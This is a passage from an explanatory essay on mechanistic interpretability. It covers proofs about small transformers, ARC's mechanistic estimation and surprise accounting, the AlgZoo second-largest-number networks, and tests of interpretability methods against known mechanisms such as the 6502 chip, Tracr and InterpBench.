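The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees fall quickly as proofs use even less arithmetic.

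The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can improve a bound. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking all three variables together would take too long. Minimising f and g separately is quick, but the two minima may require different values of y, in which case their sum is lower than any possible value. If g depends mostly on y, the prover can average g over z, add that average to f before minimising, and minimise only the small remainder separately. The prover can do this only by knowing which parts of the network barely vary, and here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

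The main obstacle is small errors that have no pattern. In these networks, attention depends almost entirely on one direction, the size of the number, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes more computation than a short proof allows. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. With four factors each off by 10 percent, for example, the worst case is an error of 46 percent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), whereas independent random errors would typically add up to about 20 percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't accumulate.

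A poor guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but the proof is wasteful. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had to inspect their failed cases to find out which. Some evidence suggests that the guarantee tends to be better when the explanation is more faithful, meaning that it more closely describes what the network itself does. Among proofs that treat attention as depending only on size, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention came closer to fitting that description. Even where this relationship was clearest, it accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation.

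### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Gross and colleagues conceded that their proofs had produced no qualitatively new insight. Some of the same researchers did gain a new insight when they studied networks with neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied "pizza" networks with p = 59 and asked how ReLU neurons double an angle.

Nearly every neuron in their main network worked at a single frequency. At that frequency, it received a wave shifted by some phase φ, and its output weights formed a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The phases of different neurons were spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral:

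∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The standard way to approximate the area under a curve is to add up thin rectangles, and here each neuron supplies one. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how tall it is, and its weights determine the width. The input contains only the half angle w(a+b)/2, but the total depends on the full angle w(a+b), as the pizza algorithm requires.

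When Yip and colleagues tried every input, the neurons' sum differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. The error bound they could prove from the weights, in time proportional to the number of neurons, was 48 to 70 percent. Their proof relies on the curve's slope never exceeding 2, and it has to add up the rectangles' errors as if they all had the same sign, although errors from crowded and sparse stretches of the circle partly cancel. The explanation is therefore much more accurate than they could prove, and Yip and colleagues say they lack an efficient way to calculate the cancellation.

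Of the 151 trained networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies always matched. Across those 100, the actual error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies.

Their analysis also explained why the clock formula fitted the network's scores better than the pizza formula, accounting for 98 percent of the variance against 86 percent, even though the network worked like a pizza. Most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the pizza score vanishes but −cos(w(a−b)) reaches its maximum of 1, so the second wave favours the right answer where the main one gives no information.

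### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues, and concluded from it that proofs are too strict for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate because no one has found a reason to expect anything else. ARC wants explanations to allow this kind of reasoning, in which we assume quantities are unrelated by default and revise the estimate whenever someone points out a connection.

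*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) tried this on a transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers. Wu described each quantity inside the network by ten representative values and usually treated separate quantities as independent. The method estimated the average probability of a correct answer as 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990. When he added random noise to the weights, the method overestimated this probability by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Although an estimate carries no guarantee, this is still far closer than the short proofs came on similar networks.

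ARC now calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate: a network's accuracy or other average behaviour is estimated by deduction from its weights, without running it on sampled inputs. We can always make a crude estimate, even before looking at the weights. For example, we can estimate that a network choosing among ten answers is right 10 percent of the time.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling, using a network that takes n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a simple argument from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1, assuming that the other inputs also give 1 for some unknown reason. A mechanistic estimator may count only what it has checked, so it returns 100/2ⁿ. It would need an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1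 before it could return 1.

How good does an estimate have to be? ARC compares its error with that of random sampling at the same computing cost. For a network with accuracy p, the typical error (the standard error) after N random samples is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

ARC's 432-parameter network has an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Estimating that accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a standard error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate with the same number of multiplications. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of a network, either trained from different starting points or altered by adding noise to the weights.

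### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always makes this possible. Intuitively, a gap between a naive estimate and the truth must have a cause. Consider the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" with random inputs. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/16. The true figure is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. Given an explanation that includes the shared input, an estimator can correct the estimate without running the circuit. If there is no such structure and the gap is an accident of a limited number of cases, the estimator can use its available compute to check those cases directly.

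In its first form, the matching sampling principle says that for every network design M there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the parameters there is an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ or shorter. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to finish in about the time of 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error has to satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − average output)² ≤ ε² · variance of the output

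The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. Setting ε = 0.01 gives the 10,000 runs and typical error of 0.2 percentage points in the example above.

This version has a hole in it, as ARC explains, because π could simply state the answer. ARC's repair is to give the network a second input, a context c. The estimator must estimate the average output for a randomly chosen c, and only its average error over all contexts counts:

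average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average output given c)² ≤ ε² · average over c of the variance given c

There are far too many contexts for a short explanation to list every answer, so π has to contain something more general.

A third requirement, that the estimator be mechanistic, remains imprecise because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic." ARC researcher Jacob Hilton says in *Low probability estimation* that his team can confidently classify most cases but can't yet give outsiders a definition they could check. The principle itself is also unproven. ARC has evidence for it in networks with random weights, which have little structure to find, but trained networks are harder because the explanation has to capture the structure that training added.

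### Counting surprise

Matching sampling is a practical target, and an estimate could reach it while leaving much of a network unexplained. For a stricter test ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much remains coincidental once an explanation and its own checks are counted:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability q has log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. Each thing an explanation relies on that just happens to be true, such as a weight being positive, also adds bits of surprise.

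ARC works through the example of a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

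Next, the NOT gates follow a regular pattern across the circuit's two halves. This observation takes 15 bits to state and removes only slightly more than 15 bits of surprise, bringing the total to 107.17. The last observation builds on it: wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Together, the two patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so the circuit computes "something or its negation", which is always true. The explanation is now 23 bits long and leaves no surprise.

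Twenty-three bits is also the best anyone should expect. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR, so there was no further pattern to discover. ARC generalises this by saying that a mechanistic estimate amounts to full understanding if its total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that selected the model, which measure how much searching training did to find those weights. By this criterion, ARC counts its 10-parameter network as understood but not its 432-parameter network.

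Surprise accounting gives a way to judge whether a list that meets the four conditions of Palumbo and colleagues is a good enough explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the explanation with the least total surprise, and then it is good enough. If the network generalises, a shorter explanation will have less total surprise than the table. The measure resembles minimum description length, an older principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest description of some data. But under that principle, someone could replace ARC's circuit with a simpler one that always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting requires an explanation of the circuit as it is.

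The requirement is hard to check because nobody can directly read off how many bits of optimisation a training run applied. The storage size of the weights gives an upper limit, but the true figure may be much lower. Wu had not counted the bits for his estimator and strongly suspected that it used more than allowed, despite its accuracy. Hilton says that ARC also found it confusing to explain why a requirement stated in bits was the right one. The purpose of a comparison with sampling is obvious, because it measures something people want to do.

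### Is accuracy the right thing to explain?

Explaining why a network is accurate may seem different from explaining how it works. Networks using either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm can be 100 percent accurate at modular addition, so a correct estimate of accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. An estimate can also be correct because two errors cancel.

ARC answers that the estimate must be derived from the weights, so different mechanisms require different derivations. Averaging over contexts or over noisy copies of the network makes chance cancellation much less likely. The framework applies to any average, not only accuracy. Gross and colleagues likewise note that proofs can cover any formally defined measure of performance.

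That condition is easy to meet for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. It is much harder to meet for a language model, because nobody has formally defined the texts it will receive or what makes a reply good. ARC suggests that a second network could generate realistic inputs from random numbers, which would define "typical inputs" exactly. Any explanation would then also have to cover the generator.

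Average accuracy also barely reflects rare events. A network that fails once in a billion runs has almost the same accuracy as one that never fails. ARC sees estimating the probability of such failures as the main practical use of its standard. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that knowledge, it would take around 10¹⁸ samples to see the catastrophe even once. Experiments on trained models have not yet confirmed this benefit. In those Hilton describes, on transformers with one to four layers, the best method based on the model's internals beat plain sampling but did worse than sampling methods that deliberately targeted rare cases.

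### Explanations that no person can read

ARC does not require π to be understandable to people. It can be as long as the network's list of parameters and just as unreadable, because only an algorithm has to use it. Hilton grants that "explanation" may be a poor word for π. In *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

This standard does not measure understanding if understanding has to happen in a person's head. ARC argues that large networks probably contain structures too complex for any person to grasp fully, so requiring explanations to be readable would limit them to partial accounts. It also argues that whether something counts as an explanation should depend on what it makes possible. An algorithm that can deduce how often a network will fail, without observing any failures, has captured real information about the network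 even if nobody can put that information into words.

Both sides have a point, because even for transformers that pick the largest number, a readable account and an accurate estimate don't always go together. "Attend most to the largest number and copy it" is easy to remember, but the best guarantee that Gross and colleagues proved with its help, short of running every input, was 95.3 percent. Wu's estimate was within 0.002 percentage points of the measured figure on his original network, but he computed it by carrying thousands of ten-value summaries through the weights, and reading them wouldn't show that the network picks the largest number.

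## How far does complete explanation reach, from 10 parameters to 432?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried its standard on its own trained networks. Its AlgZoo, released in January 2026, covers four families of tasks, and ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 0.4, −1.2, 2.0, for example, the answer is position 1, because only 2.0 is larger than 0.4. ARC analyzed three of these networks, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters.

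### One design, three sizes

These recurrent networks read each number once, updating their hidden state as they go. The state starts at zero, and each update applies the weights in table A to the old state and those in table B to the new number. Table C then turns the final hidden state into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. Because the hidden state is the network's only memory, it must keep any information C uses about the early numbers, including their positions, through every later update.

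B has one weight for each hidden neuron. A has one from each hidden neuron to every hidden neuron, including itself, and C has one from each hidden neuron to every position. The network has no biases.

| Hidden neurons | Sequence length | Parameters (B + A + C) | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
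| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

The accuracies are for random numbers from the standard bell curve, which is centred on zero, so about half of the inputs are negative.

ARC's hand-built networks are more accurate than the trained ones at every size, although the largest needs six extra neurons. But a good hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one, which may work differently.

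### Ten parameters

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. Call the numbers x and y, in the order the network reads them, and call the two hidden neurons u and v. When ARC's hand-built network reads x, it sets

u = ReLU(x)

v = ReLU(−x)

This is the pair of neurons that computes an absolute value, except that here the network keeps the two halves apart. When it reads y, it sets

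new u = ReLU(−u + v + y)

new v = ReLU(u − v − y)

It then scores position 1 as new u − new v, and position 2 as new v − new u.

For the inputs 3 and 1, u is 3 and v is 0 after the first number. After the second, u is ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and v is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 for position 1 and 2 for position 2, so the network correctly picks the second number. It is right for every other pair too. After the first number, u − v equals x whether x is positive or negative, so the final scores are always y − x and x − y, and position 1 has the higher score exactly when x is the smaller number.

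Gradient descent found the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but with less tidy sizes. ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the entries of B were +1 and −1, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The second step of the trained network is then

new u = ReLU(−p·u + q·v + y)

new v = ReLU(r·u − s·v − y)

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

If x is positive, then u = x and v = 0, so new u is active when y is above p·x, and new v is active when y is below r·x. Since p is at most 1 and r is at least 1, this gives three regions. Only new v is active when y is small, both neurons are active when y is close to x, and only new u is active when y is large. Negative values of x give three more regions in the same way. Within each of the six regions, the same neurons stay active, so the scores are weighted sums of x and y.

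In four regions, only one neuron is active after the second number. New u is active alone only where y is larger than x, and it favours position 1, which is correct. New v is active alone only where y is smaller than x, and it favours position 2, which is also correct. Mistakes can happen only in the two regions around the line x = y, where both neurons are active and pull in opposite directions. There, the score for position 2 minus the score for position 1 is

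a·x − b·y

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the weights. If a and b were equal, the network would switch its answer exactly where x = y and would never make a mistake.

Equality doesn't require the hand-built network's weights. With C unchanged, p = s = ½ and q = r = 1½ would work just as well, because r exceeds 1 by as much as p falls short of it. Training only has to get this balance right, and in the trained network a and b differ by about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If a is larger, the network wrongly treats 1 as larger than 1.0003, but it orders 1 and 1.001 correctly.

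The error rate follows from this difference. Plot every pair of inputs as a point, with x across and y up. The mistakes fill two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, between the line x = y and the line where the network switches its answer. Each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Pairs of bell-curve numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the combined width of the wedges divided by the full circle:

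(2 / 4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

The measured error rate is very close to this figure, which ARC calculated with a handful of arithmetic operations. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also counted the surprise, in bits, of everything it had to check along the way:

- The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
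- Finding which of the two coefficients is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron cost 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a and b in the other two regions cost 22 bits, or 11 bits each, because each is a match to within 1 part in 2¹¹.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains once the explanation is given, because the calculation is nearly exact. (The 4-bit item already follows from the sizes in the 14-bit item, so a thriftier count would be about 36.)

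This counts as full understanding in ARC's sense only if training used at least about 40 bits of optimisation to select the network. Nobody has measured that number. ARC argues that 40 is plausible because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal for the network to be so accurate, and this near-equality accounts for more than half of the total.

### Thirty-two parameters

Checking each region works for sequences of two numbers, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. Every hidden neuron is either on or off at each step, so two neurons over two steps have at most 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, of which only six occur. Four neurons over three steps have at most 4,096 patterns, and sixteen neurons over ten steps have at most 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Most of those patterns never occur, but far too many remain to check.

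A region-by-region explanation of the largest network would fail both of ARC's tests. At 32 bits per weight, the 432 weights take up 13,824 bits, and training can't have used more bits of optimisation than that. An explanation with one bit of surprise per region would exceed this limit before it had covered 14,000 regions. It would also need more computation than random sampling, because a sampled run takes the same amount of arithmetic however many regions there are.

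ARC judged that even the 32-parameter network was too deep to explain by brute force alone, so it looked for approximate symmetries. In the hand-built network for two numbers, for example, negating both inputs and swapping the two neurons leaves every calculation the same except that the scores change sign. The right answer changes in the same way, because negating two numbers reverses which of them is smaller. Anything proved for positive x therefore also holds for negative x, so a proof needs to cover only three of the six regions.

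In a trained network, weights that a perfect symmetry would make equal are only roughly equal. Treating them as equal leaves fewer regions to check and fewer bits to count, but makes the estimate less accurate. ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computing. Over many noisy copies of the network, the method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

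That is a much narrower result than for ten parameters, where the mechanistic estimate was clearly better. ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but adds that this is less clear. The approximations leave some of the behaviour unexplained, and the number of bits of optimisation is again unknown.

The analysis did lead to a better network. ARC's hand-built version is wrong about once in 10,000 sequences, while the trained one is wrong about once in 67.

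### Neurons that track the maximum

For the 432-parameter network, ARC changed its approach and looked for features in the hidden state. It numbers the sixteen hidden neurons from 0 to 15. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If we round their weights to whole numbers and call the latest input x, their updates are

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

Both neurons start at zero. At each step, the new N2 is the old sum N2 + N4, and the new N4 is the amount by which x exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of x and the old sum, so it is always the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

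Neurons 6 and 7 take their main inputs from this pair:

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number, x, falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 measures how far x falls short of the out-of-date maximum in neuron 2, which doesn't yet include the number just before x. Adding x to neuron 6 therefore gives the maximum of the whole sequence so far, leaving out the number just before x. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

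Neuron 1 combines all four:

new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

Before the update, N2 + N4 is the maximum so far, and N7 is that maximum minus the previous number. Subtracting N7 from N2 + N4 therefore leaves the previous number. Adding N6 turns this into a leave-one-out maximum, which the network then compares with x. As a result, N1 + x is the maximum of all the numbers except the one two places before the latest.

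The sequence 2, 5, 3, 1 shows the five neurons at work:

| Number just read | N2 | N4 | N7 | N6 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After the last number, adding 1 to neuron 7 gives 5, the overall maximum. Adding 1 to neuron 6 also gives 5, so leaving out the 3 doesn't change the maximum. But adding 1 to neuron 1 gives only 3, so leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 3. The number two places back must have been the largest, and the second-largest is 3.

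Leave-one-out maxima are generally useful for this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 percent accurate. The computed maxima can't go below zero, so they misstate the second-largest number when it is negative. With ten inputs drawn from a bell curve, that happens when at most one is positive, which is 11 times in 1,024, or about 1.1 percent of the time. This may account for much of the network's remaining error.

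### What is missing at 432 parameters

The five neurons in this account have 85 incoming weights between them, about a fifth of the network's parameters. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC has not found a similar explanation for them. The trained network has 16 hidden neurons and the hand-built one has 22, so the trained network can't be a copy. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to anything in the hand-built network.

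The rounding is also a problem. Suppose the weights that carry the maximum forward were 0.98 instead of 1. Over nine steps, a stored maximum would shrink to 0.98⁹, or about 83 percent, of its value. The largest of ten numbers drawn from a bell curve averages about 1.54, which would shrink to about 1.28. That error of 0.26 is serious because the second- and third-largest numbers are typically only about 0.35 apart. It would also affect neurons 6, 7 and 1, which all depend on neuron 2. ARC has not tracked errors of this kind through its account, and it says they matter more as the neurons become more complex.

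The network's accuracy of 95.3 percent can't be derived from "these neurons track maxima" without also accounting for the remaining neurons and the errors. The same description would fit a network that was right 90 or 99 percent of the time. ARC therefore considers its explanation incomplete, even though its description of the five neurons seems correct. The researchers expect that finishing the explanation will require combining features like these with the symmetry-based checks from the smaller networks, and automating most of the work.

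ARC has posed an open challenge to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. It also released five more networks with the same design but different random starting points, and a good method should work on those too. Fully understanding the larger AlgZoo networks would be harder than matching sampling on them, and ARC thinks even matching sampling on most of them would be "a major research breakthrough".

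### Attempts by outsiders

ARC also posted the study on the forum LessWrong, where readers took up the 432-parameter network. One of them looked at the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous hidden state and found that a simple formula fitted them well:

signal ≈ a · M + b · max(S, 0)

Here M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the coefficients a and b depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number arrived. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variance in the signals, but closer to 95 percent for some subsets.

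This fits what ARC had derived from the weights, which is that neuron 6 receives M unless the largest number was the one read at the previous step, in which case it receives S, or zero if S is negative. So the coefficients are always 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. The fit extends the pattern to neuron 8. But a good fit doesn't explain how the weights produce the coefficients, and the reader had worked that out only in part. Most of the other neurons were still unexamined. The reader also didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, which it has to report.

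Martin Keane, another reader, focused on that last question. He set every input to zero except the two largest, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 percent. With only two nonzero inputs, he could follow how the hidden state changed after each one. He sorted most of the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy, so an explanation can leave out little of the network.

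In Keane's account, the network stores position as an angle. After an important number arrives, the hidden state moves along a spiral, turning a little further at each step, so the angle indicates how many steps have passed. The output table C converts the angle into scores for the positions. Keane calls this mechanism the "phase wheel".

The spiral alone isn't enough. If the two largest numbers are in positions 3 and 7, the network has to tell whether the larger one came first or second, and the main spiral has the same shape in both cases. Keane found that the hidden states differ by a smaller offset, about a quarter as large, which he could write as

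offset = f(position of the largest) − f(position of the second-largest)

with the same function f both times. Swapping the two positions reverses the sign of the offset. In each case it lowers the score of the position that holds the largest number and raises the score of the position that holds the second-largest.

This is the most complete public account of how the network turns the information it stores into a position. ARC replied encouragingly but asked Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. To do that, he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network ran.

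ARC researcher Winer (2026) later set out what this requirement excludes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Winer's rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen, "for any object". If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, you can't assume in a mechanistic argument that they are correlated in general. The rule also applies to anything built out of the network, however elaborate, so you can't take the shape of the spiral or the offset from recorded activations and then assume that it holds for all inputs.

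In Keane's experiment with the inputs, the network makes no mistakes when only the two largest numbers are present, so its errors on ordinary sequences must come from the other eight. An account of how it handles two numbers can explain why it is usually right, but a good estimate of its accuracy also has to predict how often the other eight cause errors.

After ARC's reply, Keane worked more directly with the weights. He noticed that the pattern of active and inactive neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. Knowing that pattern tells us whether each ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, so each step is a multiplication by a table of weights, and the tables for all the later steps can be multiplied into one. Keane calculated this combined table for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

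Keane found that the tables' spectral radius depended on the order of the two numbers. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a table would stretch a list of numbers at each step if applied repeatedly. It was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the second-largest did. Three combinations of hidden neurons accounted for 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the scores when the largest came first, and one accounted for 87 to 93 percent when the second-largest did.

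This makes the problem much smaller, since ten positions give 90 ordered pairs, far fewer than the astronomical number of possible on-off patterns. However, it assumes the on-off pattern is known, and Keane found those patterns for the simplified inputs. On an ordinary sequence, the other eight numbers can switch neurons on or off and change the table. Keane wasn't sure he had followed ARC's brief, and his result doesn't include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

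### The position in late 2026

As far as is publicly known, nobody had met the challenge by early December 2026, either by hand or with an AI system. The Alignment Research Center's own recent results are for untrained networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of a random multilayer perceptron without running it, and does so more accurately than sampling when the network is wide. The paper compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to show that an estimate can stay accurate as training changes the weights. Winer describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it and pass it on to the estimator as advice.

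ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have since opened the base case to outsiders in a contest called WhestBench. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and try to predict each neuron's average activation more accurately than sampling can with a similar amount of computing. The organisers call the same problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks, and report that ARC's method for wide random networks breaks down as depth grows. That is a bad sign for the 432-parameter network even apart from its training, because the network is ten layers deep and only 16 neurons wide when written out step by step.

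In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back to lead ARC, still lists automatically finding explanations of trained networks as a goal. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, including this one, before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which he thinks is less than 50 percent likely. So far, the explanation has been much harder to find for the 432-parameter network. Gradient descent produced the network, but researchers who already use AI assistance extensively have not yet explained it.

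## Do interpretability methods find mechanisms that were put there on purpose?

Nobody knows exactly how ARC's 432-parameter network works, so it is hard to judge how close the partial explanations have come. Some researchers therefore test interpretability methods on systems whose workings they already know and compare the results with the true mechanisms.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

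The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods of brain analysis to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, and engineers understand it at every level. The simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain. The "behaviours" under study were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

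Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked which of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which any program can use, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

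Other methods were no more helpful. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. A method that reduced all the activity to six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but that doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

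The test was hard in one respect, because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. But a lack of data can't explain the failure.

Disabling parts one at a time can mislead even in a very small system. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network that plays Space Invaders, the same single-hidden-neuron network that The Transmitter essay describes. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did little harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. This can happen if the connection limits the neuron's activity, because too much activity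 can hurt performance even when silencing the neuron does not.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore silenced parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in performance from adding it, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added one by one. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, whichever comes first raises the score from 0 to 1. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½, although silencing either one alone would make it look useless. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the game-playing network.

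A Shapley value measures how much a part matters, but not what it computes. Because this network evolved, there was also no designed mechanism to compare the ranking with.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, provides such a mechanism for transformers. It turns program instructions that work on each position separately into multilayer perceptrons, and instructions that gather information from several positions into attention modules.

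One short program reads a sequence of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three steps:

1. Mark each position with 1 if its letter is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the input "x a c x", the steps give these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
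|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions here, twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the output. A perceptron reads the dimension for "x" and writes the mark. An attention module then does steps 2 and 3 together. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, and the compiler makes the selected positions share almost all of the weight equally. At position 3, each of the first three marks gets a weight of one third, so the output is (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

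A method that finds mechanisms should pick out this perceptron and this attention module. The network also has a second perceptron and a second attention module, which do nothing and are there only because the standard design alternates the two.

The usual objection to compiled networks is that no trained network looks like them. A method could do well on them just because every variable has its own labelled dimension, and Lindner and colleagues call such success "a minimum bar". They tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14.

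For a program that sorts numbers, however, the squeezed network was almost perfectly accurate but used a different method. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible position and switched on the one that matched a number's destination, while the squeezed network stored the destination as a single quantity. Training had made the network more natural, but the researchers could no longer rely on the original program as the ground truth for how it worked.

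### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

*InterpBench* aims to produce natural-looking weights while keeping the known mechanism. It assigns each step of a program to one part of a transformer, then trains the transformer so that tampering with that part has the same effect as tampering with that step.

If we run the fraction program on "x a c x" but replace its marks with those from "a a x a", which are 0, 0, 1, 0, it outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. During training, the researchers make the same replacement in the part of the transformer assigned to the marks, and adjust the weights until the transformer gives those outputs too.

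This isn't enough on its own, because unassigned parts can still affect the output. *InterpBench* therefore also replaces the activations of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. Of its 86 transformers, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once.

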